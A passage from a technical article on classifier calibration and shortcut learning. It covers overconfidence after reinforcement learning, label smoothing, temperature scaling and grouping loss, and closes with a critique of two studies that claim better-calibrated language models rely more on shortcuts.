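Other work reports that reinforcement learning makes calibration worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes models that become excessively confident in wrong answers, and argues that the training updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error. The two findings are compatible, because the Qwen3 models were already so overconfident that they had little room to get worse. The direction of miscalibration also depends on the reward. Among rewards that vary with the model's confidence, some tend to produce overconfident models and others underconfident ones (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, 2026).

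For a fine-tuned language model, the most useful control is a histogram of the starting model's confidence on the same questions. If that histogram already has the spike near 1, a shortcut in the fine-tuning data didn't create it.

### Distribution shift without a shortcut

A model can become overconfident on new data simply because the inputs are harder to read. Blur, noise or a different camera removes some of the detail the model uses. Its accuracy drops, and its confidence usually drops less. In the histogram, the confidence distribution shifts slightly to the left, and the line marking accuracy shifts further left.

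Hekler and colleagues measured this on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 photographs that other researchers collected later by the original ImageNet procedure. The photographs have the same thousand classes, and nobody chose them to make any particular cue unreliable. The ECE of three older designs rose by between 0.016 and 0.051.

An ordinary shift and a failing shortcut often occur together. Suppose a model for detecting collapsed lungs moves to a second hospital, which has a different scanner and fewer patients with chest drains. The model's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and its mean confidence from 0.91 to 0.88, so the gap grows from +0.01 to +0.08. To separate the two explanations, one can select cases from the new hospital so that drains accompany collapsed lungs as often as they did in the old one. If the gap stays at +0.08, the missing drains are not the reason for it. If it shrinks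 towards +0.01, they are a likely cause. One can also run the reverse experiment by degrading the old hospital's images with blur or noise while leaving the drains visible. A change in prevalence can also cause a gap, and needs a separate correction within each group.

### Underconfidence in newer image models

ConvNeXt was one of the underconfident newer models that Hekler and colleagues tested on ImageNet. It had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was roughly 0.77. Dividing its scores by one fitted number cut the ECE to 0.016, so most of the miscalibration came from the scale of the scores.

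On ImageNet-V2, the newer models made more mistakes, but their ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037. This happened because the distribution shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both old and new models. If a shift adds 0.04 to the gap (confidence minus accuracy), an overconfident model that starts at +0.03 ends at +0.07 and looks worse calibrated, while an underconfident model that starts at −0.09 ends at −0.05 and looks better calibrated.

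When a shortcut stops working, accuracy falls relative to confidence. In an underconfident model this may reduce the ECE, so ECE can mislead someone checking for a shortcut. The change in the signed gap between confidence and accuracy from one dataset to another is a better measure.

Hekler and colleagues list the architecture, the scale of pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes of the underconfidence, but they didn't isolate the cause. The architecture alone can't explain the behaviour under shift, because the pattern disappeared when they fine-tuned the models on photographs of skin lesions. On those photographs, the ECE rose along with the error as image quality got worse, including for ConvNeXt.

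### Label smoothing, mixup and strong regularisation

Some training methods lower confidence on purpose. Label smoothing replaces the usual training target, 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, with a softer one. In the notation of Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, with C classes and a smoothing strength λ, usually between 0.01 and 0.1, the new target is:

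ỹ = (1 − λ) y + λ / C

With ten classes and λ = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for every other class. A network that matches these targets perfectly never has a confidence above 0.91. If it is right 96% of the time, its gap is −0.05. The histogram peaks somewhat below 1, and its last bin is almost empty.

Mixup works in a similar way. It blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, so a picture made of 70% cat and 30% dog has the target 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Many of the training targets are therefore well below 1, which tends to lower the network's confidence on ordinary images.

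Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with several losses. Standard training gave an accuracy of 92.95% and a signed gap of +4.7 percentage points. Label smoothing gave 93.11% and −4.8. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently, gave 93.08% and +1.6. The training data were identical and the accuracies differed by less than 0.2 points, but someone who saw only the reliability diagrams might suspect that the standard network had learned something worse from its data.

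Strong regularisation also causes underconfidence, because it keeps a network's scores small. The *LiST* experiments show this with a limit called the Lipschitz constant, L. A network f obeys the limit if, for any two inputs x and x′:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

In words, moving the input by some distance can move the scores by at most L times that distance. With a small L, the network can't go from "certainly a cat" to "certainly a dog" between two similar images. It has to spread its probability over several classes near the border, even where the right answer is clear. The networks below differ only in L:

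| L | Accuracy (%) | Signed gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | −23.0 |
| 4 | 78.2 | −13.5 |
| 16 | 85.5 | −3.2 |
| 32 | 86.7 | +1.5 |
| 128 | 88.6 | +5.5 |

Changing the limit alone, with the same images and labels, moves the network from severe underconfidence to clear overconfidence. The sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy can therefore depend on a training setting. The limit may also change which features a network learns, so this result doesn't prove that all five networks rely on the same cues.

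The method the paper is named after uses this relationship to calibrate a network. After each epoch, Chiron and colleagues measure the signed gap between confidence and accuracy on held-out data, then tighten L if the network is overconfident and loosen it if it is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35, with a gap of −0.15 points. Because this procedure is designed to give the model a clean reliability diagram, the diagram is very little evidence of what the model has learned.

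The control for all these methods is to read the training configuration and, if possible, retrain with the setting turned off or reduced. If the gap changes a lot while the accuracy stays the same, the setting probably causes much of the gap.

### Temperature scaling

Developers can also correct confidences after training, most commonly by temperature scaling. With z for the scores, k for the classes and T for the positive number that divides every score, called the temperature, the new confidence is:

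q̂ = max over k of softmax(z / T)ₖ

Temperature scaling divides the classifier's scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidences, and one below 1 raises them. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for cat, dog and fox become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The prediction is still cat, because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

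This simple correction works well on matched test data. For the overconfident ResNet on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, lower than with several more flexible methods.

Berta and colleagues explain theoretically why adjusting one number, the temperature, can be enough to calibrate a classifier. They analyse a linear classifier for two equally common classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. The direction of the classifier's weight vector determines its error rate, and the vector's length determines how confident it is. The classifier is calibrated when the length matches the quality of the direction. Temperature scaling corrects the length without changing the direction. The direction also determines how much each feature counts relative to the others, so temperature scaling can't make such a classifier rely less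 on a shortcut.

The same holds for any network, because temperature scaling changes no predictions. For example, a two-class model might always answer with confidence 0.99 on a test set where 90% of examples are aligned and 10% are conflicting. If it is right on 98% of the aligned examples and 40% of the conflicting ones, its overall accuracy is 92.2% and the pooled gap is about +0.07. A temperature of 1.86 lowers every confidence to 0.922, which removes the pooled gap. But the model is still right on only 40% of the conflicting examples, so its confidence on them exceeds its accuracy by 0.52.

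Before drawing conclusions from a well-calibrated plot, one should find out whether it shows raw confidences or ones adjusted by temperature scaling. If the developer has saved the raw scores, redrawing the plots with the temperature T set to 1 takes a few minutes. A fitted temperature well above 1 generally means that the original model was overconfident.

### Recalibration when the data change

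A temperature fitted on familiar data may be wrong for new data. Hekler and colleagues fitted several recalibration methods on ordinary ImageNet images and tested them on images corrupted at five levels of severity. The methods helped newer models at the two mildest levels but stopped helping as the corruption got worse. For the EVA model, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5, probably because it had raised the confidences of an underconfident model and the shift then pushed them further above the accuracy. The older ResNet and Vision Transformer benefited more consistently on real-world shifts.

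Recalibration can produce a misleading contrast between datasets. A recalibrated model may have almost no gap on matched data and a clear positive gap on new data, as it would if a shortcut had failed, even though the raw model was underconfident on both datasets and only less so on the new one. Plotting the raw confidences on both datasets separates the effect of the correction from the effect of the shift.

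Roschewitz and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with 420 models on eight image tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms, and with real changes of scanner, location or population. Adding a few images unrelated to the task, photographs of textures, to the recalibration data helped most under shift. About one texture image for every ten ordinary ones worked well. This presumably makes the recalibrated predictions less confident, since no class is correct for a texture. However, it often made the same models worse calibrated on matched data. For ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, adding the textures often made calibration worse.

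Roschewitz and colleagues found that, among models without any later correction, those trained with label smoothing and a penalty on very concentrated predictions had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of those seven, their ECE was half that of standard training. Accuracy was similar across losses. Training a model to be less confident can therefore improve its calibration on shifted data without making its predictions noticeably better. Finding out whether a model has stopped using a shortcut requires measuring its accuracy on data where the shortcut is reversed.

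Several of these causes can affect one model at the same time, and they can cancel out. The patterns in this table are therefore starting points for a check:

| Cause | Typical pattern | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting the log loss | Held-out confidences crowd near 1 and exceed accuracy, while the training plot looks calibrated | Compare the training and held-out plots, and compare the difference in ECE with the difference in error |
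| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Nearly all answers, right or wrong, fall in the top bin | Plot the starting model on the same questions |
| Shift without a shortcut | Accuracy drops more than confidence, so the signed gap rises | Keep the link between cue and label fixed and vary only the other conditions |
| Label smoothing or mixup | Confidences stop short of 1 and bars rise above the diagonal | Read the training configuration and retrain without the method |
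| Strong regularisation | Confidences spread towards low values, often with lower accuracy | Retrain at several strengths and watch the signed gap |
| Temperature scaling | The pooled gap is near zero on matched data but may return on new data | Redraw the plots from raw scores and check which data set the temperature |

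## Why a shortcut can leave the plots looking perfect

A model can have a large gap without having learned a shortcut. A model can also rely on a shortcut for every answer and still have no gap on matched test data, as a small invented example shows.

### Two models with the same plots

Suppose half the X-rays in a set show a collapsed lung and the rest show healthy lungs. A chest drain appears in 90% of the collapsed-lung images and 10% of the healthy ones. Model A uses only the drain, so it is right for 90% of the images in each class. Model B uses only the outline of the lung and is also right 90% of the time, both in images where the drain is misleading and in those where it isn't. Both models give every answer a confidence of 0.9.

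On 1,000 matched test images, each model is right 900 times. Each histogram is a single bar at 0.9, and each reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. Both models have an ECE of zero, a Brier score of 0.09 and a log loss of 0.325. Plotting the probability of a collapsed lung instead of the confidence gives two points per model, at 0.1 and 0.9, again on the diagonal.

The models differ once the images are separated into aligned and conflicting ones:

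| Test images | Number | Accuracy of A | Gap of A | Accuracy of B | Gap of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 900 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Conflicting | 100 | 0.0 | +0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Model A is slightly underconfident on the aligned images and extremely overconfident on the conflicting ones. Weighted by their shares, the two gaps contribute 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09 and 0.1 × 0.9 = +0.09, which cancel. The ECE takes the absolute value only after averaging within the bin, so it misses both gaps.

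Sorting B's answers into right and wrong would also produce gaps of −0.1 and +0.9, as it would for any calibrated model whose confidence is always 0.9. Unlike B's, A's errors coincide with a property of the images that anyone could record without running the model.

The smaller a group, the less the other cases need to deviate to hide its gap. If a group with share π has gap g, an average gap of −πg / (1 − π) in the remaining cases brings the total to zero. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) found a similar effect in a related method, conformal prediction. A conformal classifier returns a set of labels for each image, using a threshold chosen so that the set contains the true label in, say, 90% of cases. On Waterbirds, the sets contained the true label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Those birds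 made up 2.5% of the images, so falling 39 points short of 90% lowered the total by only one point. Choosing a separate threshold for each group raised the figure for these birds to about 85% without changing the model.

### Why training produces calibrated shortcuts

Ordinary training would push model A to exactly the confidence it has in the example. If a share q of the cases with a given cue are positive, giving them all the probability p costs an average log loss of:

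−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probability p equals q, the share of training examples with the cue that also have the label. If q is 0.9, predicting 0.9 gives a loss of 0.325, while predicting 0.8 gives 0.362 and predicting 0.99 gives 0.470. The loss depends only on how often the cue and the label go together in the training data, not on why they do.

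Training to minimize log loss also favors adding the shortcut to a model that already uses the genuine feature. Suppose model C combines the drain and the lung outline in the best possible way. The two agree in 82% of the images and are then right 98.8% of the time. In the other 18% they disagree and are equally likely to be right, so C's confidence is 0.5. Its accuracy is still 90%, but its log loss is 0.179, a little over half that of A or B.

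Model C is also perfectly calibrated on matched data, and its partial use of the drain doesn't show there either. It is right on 45% of conflicting images, with a mean confidence of 0.55, and on 95% of aligned images, with a mean confidence of 0.94. These gaps of +0.10 and −0.01 are smaller than A's, but they cancel in the same way.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove a general result of this kind. They call a model calibrated by group if, within each group, a share r of the cases given probability r are positive. Let L(f) be the model's expected loss, and L* the loss of the best predictor that knows both the input and the group. Then:

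average calibration error within groups ≤ 4 √( (L(f) − L*) / κ )

The constant κ depends on the loss function and is 1 for squared error. A model whose squared error is within 0.0001 of the optimum therefore has an average error of at most 0.04. The guarantee is weaker for rare groups. For a group that makes up 10% of the cases, the limit is 0.063.

So training a model only to minimise the loss also tends to calibrate it by group, provided the model is flexible enough, there is enough training data, and the input approximately reveals the group. Liu and colleagues checked this with logistic regression on census records of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The error bars for men and women overlapped in every tenth of the score range, even when the researchers left gender out of the inputs. However, in the experiments in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through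 Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), ordinary training often failed to calibrate models for many groups at once.

The theorem applies to groups such as "drain" and "no drain", which the image reveals, but not to "aligned" and "conflicting", which also depend on the label. As a result, when matched data are split only by whether the cue is present, model A, which relies on the shortcut, passes the calibration check, and model B, which ignores it, fails. A gives images with a drain a 0.9 probability of a collapsed lung, and 90% of those lungs are collapsed, so A is calibrated in both groups. B is miscalibrated because, among images with a drain, the true share of collapsed lungs is 98.8% when B gives a probability of 0.9 and 50% when it gives 0.1. Liu and colleagues note that predicting each group's average, which is all A does, satisfies their criterion without being a good prediction.

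*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) applies the theorem to chest drains. In its training data, 75% of images with a collapsed lung showed a drain, and 75% of images without one showed no drain. When the two classes are equally common, the prevalence of collapsed lung is therefore 75% among images with a drain and 25% among those without, and a model trained on them learns these two rates. On test images with 50% prevalence in both groups, their classifier overestimated the risk for patients with a drain and underestimated it for those without. The error came from the learned rates, which had been correct for the training data.

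### Grouping loss

Calibration concerns averages over cases with the same confidence, so it doesn't measure differences among those cases, which grouping loss does. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. Some of them might belong to a subgroup in which everyone has cancer, and the rest to a subgroup in which only 20% do.

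The definition needs three probabilities for each prediction. S is the model's confidence. C is the share of correct answers among all cases with that confidence. Q is the true probability that the answer is correct, given everything in the input. With R equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected squared error splits into three parts:

E[(S − R)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[(Q − R)²]

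The first term is the calibration loss, the squared distance of the reliability diagram from the diagonal. It is the only term the diagram shows. The second is the grouping loss, the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same confidence. The last is the irreducible loss, which remains even for a perfect model because the input doesn't fully determine the label. A similar split holds for log loss.

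Model A's calibration loss is zero. Its accuracy within the single bin is 1 for the aligned 90% and 0 for the conflicting 10%, and the variance between the two groups is:

0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

That accounts for A's entire Brier score. The same calculation for B gives zero, because B is equally accurate in both groups.

How much of the 0.09 is grouping loss depends on how well the label can be predicted from the image, because Q depends on the input alone, while sorting images into aligned and conflicting ones requires the label. If the images contain no useful information beyond the drain and the lung outline, even the optimal model C has a squared error of 0.055. That part is irreducible, and only the remaining 0.035 is grouping loss. If a perfect reader could always tell from the image whether the lung had collapsed, the full 0.09 would be grouping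 loss.

Either way, B has the same grouping loss as A. Model A gives one confidence to images it could have separated using the lung outline, and B does the same with images it could have separated using the drain. A large grouping loss therefore shows that a model fails to use helpful information, but not that it relies on a shortcut. Distinguishing the two requires knowing which feature separates the overconfident cases from the underconfident ones. This also limits what methods for estimating grouping loss from data can reveal.

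### Why recalibration leaves the differences in place

Temperature scaling changes no predictions. Like other standard recalibration methods, it also can't treat two images differently if the model gave both the same confidence. If A's raw confidence were 0.99 instead of 0.9, recalibration would remove its calibration loss of 0.0081 but leave the other 0.09 of its Brier score.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that no recalibration function can reduce the grouping loss. The loss stays exactly the same if the function keeps different confidences distinct, as temperature scaling does, and rises if it merges confidences that had different accuracies. They tested ConvNeXt on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects. After recalibration by isotonic regression, the pooled diagram was good, but the network was strongly overconfident on one part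 of the images and underconfident on another.

Moving the decision threshold doesn't help either. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) shows that applying the right threshold to recalibrated probabilities gives the best decisions possible from the model's score alone, so doing better requires information that the score leaves out.

The presence of the shortcut is one such piece of information. Kina and Petersen recalibrated the images with and without a drain separately, and adjusted both groups to the same prevalence of collapsed lung. This raised how often their standard network ranked a collapsed lung without a drain above a healthy one with a drain from 23% to 73%. When the collapsed lung had the drain and the healthy one didn't, the figure fell from 99.5% to 73%, because the drain no longer helped. The test set had only 100 images, though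 the results were averaged over ten training runs. The method also requires someone to have identified the shortcut and to record whether each new patient has it, whereas pooled recalibration needs only the scores and labels.

### When the genuine feature is perfect

In the X-ray example, the drain adds information, so using it can improve a model's predictions, but in many image tasks the shortcut adds nothing. Networks classifying waterbirds, for example, rely on the background even though the bird's body is enough to determine the answer, and a network that had learned to recognise the body perfectly would gain nothing from the background.

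Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reproduced this with artificial data. The label y is +1 or −1, and the shortcut z equals y in 90% of the training examples. The classifier receives the input:

x = [B·z, y, δ]

Each input contains the label itself as one coordinate, so a perfect rule is available. It also contains a shortcut ten times as large as this genuine feature (B = 10) and 298 random numbers (δ). A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when the two conflicted. A two-layer network trained on similar data also stayed below 50% accuracy on reversed test data.

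One explanation is that log loss keeps falling as scores grow, even after every training example is classified correctly. This pushes a linear classifier towards the rule with the smallest weights that give every example a margin (the label times the score) of at least 1. For examples where the shortcut agrees with the label, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut is enough, while the genuine feature needs a weight of 1. The shortcut gets the other examples wrong, but the classifier can correct those by putting small weights on their random noise.

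With k conflicting examples and d noise coordinates, the squared weights of this solution sum to roughly 1/B² + 4k/d, ignoring chance fluctuations. For 100 conflicting examples, 10,000 noise coordinates and B = 10, the sum is 0.05, compared with 1 for a solution that uses only the genuine feature. Puli and colleagues prove that when conflicting examples are rare enough and B and d are large enough, the classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the genuine feature and does no better than chance on new conflicting examples.

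When they changed the loss so that it no longer rewarded ever larger margins, the two-layer network reached 100% on the reversed data. That supports the explanation, but margins are probably not the only cause. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that a linear network can still favour the shortcut when the loss penalises large margins, because features shared by most of the examples weigh more in its output. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that once the shortcut fits most examples confidently, their loss is almost flat and the network gets little signal to learn anything else. When the true class has a probability of 0.99, the gradient with respect to the score is a fiftieth of what it is at 0.5.

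The linear classifier would be right on only about 84% of matched data, and its tiny training loss suggests confidences close to 1, so its plot would probably show a clear gap. Large image networks can be much more accurate on matched data. Sagawa and colleagues trained one to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men. It was right on 94.8% of matched test images, but on only 41.1% of images in the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports similar accuracies for ordinary training, with 95.3% when the groups are weighted as in training, 81.2% when they are weighted equally and 44.9% for the worst group.

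Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training images. If they are the worst group and the network gave them all a confidence of 1, the gap between their average confidence and accuracy would be 0.59, but this would add only 0.005 to the pooled gap. The histogram would have a spike near 1 with the accuracy line close beside it, much like the histogram of a network that had learned hair colour properly but made occasional errors.

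The pooled figures can even improve while the shortcut does more damage. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the CelebA network with a much stronger penalty on large weights, its matched accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.8%, but accuracy on the worst group fell from 41.1% to 37.8%.

### Which inferences fail

A pooled plot on matched data doesn't show whether a model has learned a shortcut. Model A has learned one, and its plot is perfect. If model B's scores were about twice as large, its plot would look bad, with a confidence of 0.99 and a gap of +0.09, but the model would still ignore the drain completely.

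Comparing two models by ECE is no safer. The original A relies entirely on the shortcut but has a lower ECE than this overconfident B, so someone who chose between them by calibration would choose the wrong one. Similarly, if a model's ECE falls after retraining, the new version may rely on the shortcut less, just as much or more.

Matched accuracy supports one modest inference, provided the share of aligned examples is known. If that share is a, then even a model that gets every aligned example right must get at least this share of the conflicting ones right:

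(accuracy − a) / (1 − a)

A model with 97% accuracy on data that are 90% aligned must be right on at least 70% of the conflicting examples, so it can't be relying on the shortcut alone. For the Waterbirds network with 97.3% accuracy, where 95% of the images are aligned, the minimum is 46%. When accuracy is no higher than the aligned share, as with models A, B and C, the minimum is zero, and matched accuracy doesn't rule out a model that relies only on the shortcut.

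## Studies comparing calibration error with shortcut use in language models

Two studies looked for language models that rely heavily on shortcuts despite low calibration error. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned five models on eight text classification tasks and concluded that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts. In *Calibration vs Decision Making*, Shukla and Modi (2026) applied the same method to a larger model before and after making it forget part of its training data, and concluded that the paradox persists.

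Both studies found models with a low ECE and a large share of predictions that the studies' method flags as using shortcuts. But the flags are weak evidence of shortcuts, and the published tables don't support the claim that better calibration goes with more shortcut use.

### How the method flags a prediction

The method comes from *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021). It identifies words that strongly influenced the model's answer and are correlated with that answer in the dataset. Bihani and Rayz call a prediction "shortcut-cued" if its input contains at least one such word.

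To measure influence, both studies use integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The method starts from a baseline that carries no information, such as all zeros, and moves to the real input in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which is how fast the model's output changes as each input number changes. With F for the output, x for the input and x′ for the baseline, the attribution to input number i is:

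IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

A gradient taken only at the real input can miss an important feature. Suppose the output rises linearly from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x looks irrelevant. Along the path from the baseline, x = 0, to x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average of 0.5, times the distance of 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.

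Each word has hundreds of these values. Bihani and Rayz combine them into one score per word with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and keep the three highest-scoring words. The norm is never negative, so a word that pushed the model away from its answer can also rank among the most influential.

For the association between a word w and a label y, the studies use local mutual information (LMI):

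LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · ln( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is the share of all word occurrences that are w in texts labelled y, p(y | w) is the share of w's occurrences that are in texts labelled y, and p(y) is the share of all word occurrences that are in texts labelled y. The table gives an invented example with 100,000 words of film reviews, half of them in positive reviews.

| Word | Occurrences | In positive reviews | LMI with "positive" |
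|---|---|---|---|
| awesome | 200 | 190 | 0.0012 |
| the | 5,000 | 2,600 | 0.0010 |
| luminous | 5 | 5 | 0.00003 |

LMI tends to give common words higher scores. "The" scores almost as high as "awesome", although only 52% of its occurrences are in positive reviews, while "luminous" scores far lower despite being a perfect predictor. Du and colleagues found that the top of the ranking typically contains function words, negations, punctuation and numbers. The method treats the top 5% of words for each label as possible shortcuts.

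### Five models on eight tasks

Bihani and Rayz fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT and BART for at most three epochs. The table below shows the range across the five models for each task. F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of a class's cases the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right. The F1 values are approximate because each is the product of two published figures.

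| Dataset | Task | Shortcut-cued (%) | ECE | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film-review sentiment, two classes | 84–89 | 0.44–0.47 | 90–95 |
| CoLA | Grammatical or not | 51–67 | 0.11–0.22 | 85–88 |
| Hate | Hateful tweet or not | 92–95 | 0.36–0.48 | 61–63 |
| Irony | Ironic tweet or not | 72–86 | 0.14–0.35 | 34–65 |
| AG News | Topic of a news story | 92–97 | 0.01 | 94–95 |
| Emotion | Emotion in a tweet | 68–79 | 0.03–0.11 | 30–77 |
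| Sentiment | Tweet sentiment, several classes | 73–85 | 0.02–0.09 | 67–72 |
| TREC | Type of question | 85–97 | 0.02–0.39 | 69–94 |

The clearest case is AG News, where all five models have an ECE of 0.01 even though the method flags more than 90% of their predictions. It flags a similar share on the hate-speech task, but the ECE there is at least 0.36. Bihani and Rayz explain that the flagged words mostly lead to right answers on AG News and more often lead to wrong ones on the hate-speech task.

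They also compare DeBERTa's plots for AG News and TREC. The summary numbers are similar, with an F1 of 95.0% and an ECE of 0.01 on AG News, and 94.1% and 0.03 on TREC. But the confidence distributions look very different. Confidence matches accuracy on AG News, while many correct answers on TREC have low confidence. The flagged words more often include content words on AG News, and are more often only function words or punctuation on TREC. These differences aren't visible in a single ECE value, which is a good reason to look at the histogram as well.

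Bihani and Rayz also write that ECE doesn't penalise accurate but underconfident predictions, but their own formula does penalise them, because it uses the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence. A bin with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.9 that holds 10% of the predictions adds 0.03 to the ECE, which equals DeBERTa's entire ECE on TREC. The ECE on TREC is probably low because few predictions fall in the underconfident bins. TREC's standard test set has only 500 questions, so some of those bins may hold too few cases for a reliable estimate.

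### Whether better calibration goes with more shortcuts

Across the 40 combinations of model and task, ECE and the shortcut-cued share have a weak positive correlation (+0.14). If better-calibrated models relied more on shortcuts, the correlation would be negative. Within tasks, it is negative on CoLA, SST-2 and Sentiment, and positive on Hate, Irony, Emotion and TREC. On AG News, all five models have the same ECE.

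Bihani and Rayz instead base their conclusion on a trade-off score, F1 divided by the shortcut-cued share. They report that models with a lower ECE tend to have a lower score, and interpret the lower score as heavier use of shortcuts. But a low F1 also lowers the score. On Irony, RoBERTa has a much lower ECE than DeBERTa (0.14 against 0.35) and a much lower score (0.40 against 0.75). Its shortcut-cued share is slightly smaller, at 84% against 86%. Its score is lower because its F1 is only about 34%, compared with 65% for DeBERTa.

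They also write that BERT and RoBERTa rely more on shortcuts and appear better calibrated, while DeBERTa and BART rely less on shortcuts and appear worse calibrated. Averages computed from their table give a different picture:

| Model | Shortcut-cued, all tasks (%) | ECE, two-class tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.4 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| RoBERTa | 80.4 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| ALBERT | 82.2 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
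| BART | 79.6 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| DeBERTa | 82.8 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

DeBERTa has more flagged predictions than RoBERTa. BERT and RoBERTa are better calibrated only on the two-class tasks. On the other four tasks they have the highest calibration errors, although BERT's average would be 0.04 without its unusual 0.39 on TREC. The claim about calibration therefore depends on the two-class tasks, where some of the ECE values look wrong.

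### A possible error in the two-class results

On SST-2, DeBERTa has an F1 of about 95% and an ECE of 0.47. The two classes are about equally common, so its accuracy should also be about 95%. If it gave every answer the lowest possible confidence, 0.5, its ECE would be 0.45. To reach 0.47, it would need confidence near 0.5 on its right answers and much higher confidence on some of its wrong ones, which is very unlikely for a fine-tuned model.

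A more plausible explanation is that the calculation compared accuracy with the probability of the positive class instead of with confidence. Suppose a model predicts each class half the time, with mean confidence c and accuracy a, and c is at least as high as a. When it predicts "negative", the positive-class probability is 1 − c, so the apparent error is a + c − 1. When it predicts "positive", the error is c − a. The average is:

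½ (a + c − 1) + ½ (c − a) = c − 0.5

The reported errors of 0.44 to 0.47 would then correspond to mean confidences of 0.94 to 0.97, which are ordinary for this task. DeBERTa's real gap would be only about +0.02. The mistake would also explain why ECE rises with F1 across the five models, since more accurate models tend to be more confident.

This is an inference from the published figures that only the code could confirm. The other two-class tasks are less informative. On the hate-speech task, for example, a model with accuracy near 62% and confidence near 1 would have a real gap of almost 0.4 between the two. But if the SST-2 values are wrong, the same coding error probably affected all four tasks, and the ranking of models by calibration can't be trusted.

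### What the flags measure

The method also counts real evidence as a shortcut. For the sentence "This is awesome!", Bihani and Rayz list both "!" and "awesome" as shortcuts, but "awesome" is a genuine feature because it expresses a positive opinion in almost any review. They acknowledge that "awesome" is more dependable than the exclamation mark, and that words like "President" can be genuine cues for world news, but they include such words in the total. A model that read every review correctly would therefore also have many flagged predictions.

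It is also unclear how often the method would flag words chosen at random. The chance level for this test isn't 50%, although Bihani and Rayz describe shares above 50% as more than chance. Suppose 40% of the words in a typical text are among the top 5% for its label, which is possible because common words rank high. Three words picked at random would then include at least one top-ranked word about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³).

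The result also depends on how many influential words the method checks. Du and colleagues applied it to a BERT model trained on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The method flagged 25% of the training examples when it checked only the most influential word, 51% when it checked the top two and 66% when it checked the top three.

A model that hasn't been fine-tuned is a useful baseline, because it can't have learned shortcuts from the task's training data. Bihani and Rayz found that for some models, especially on CoLA, the flagged share fell after fine-tuning, so a large part of that share can't come from shortcuts learned in fine-tuning.

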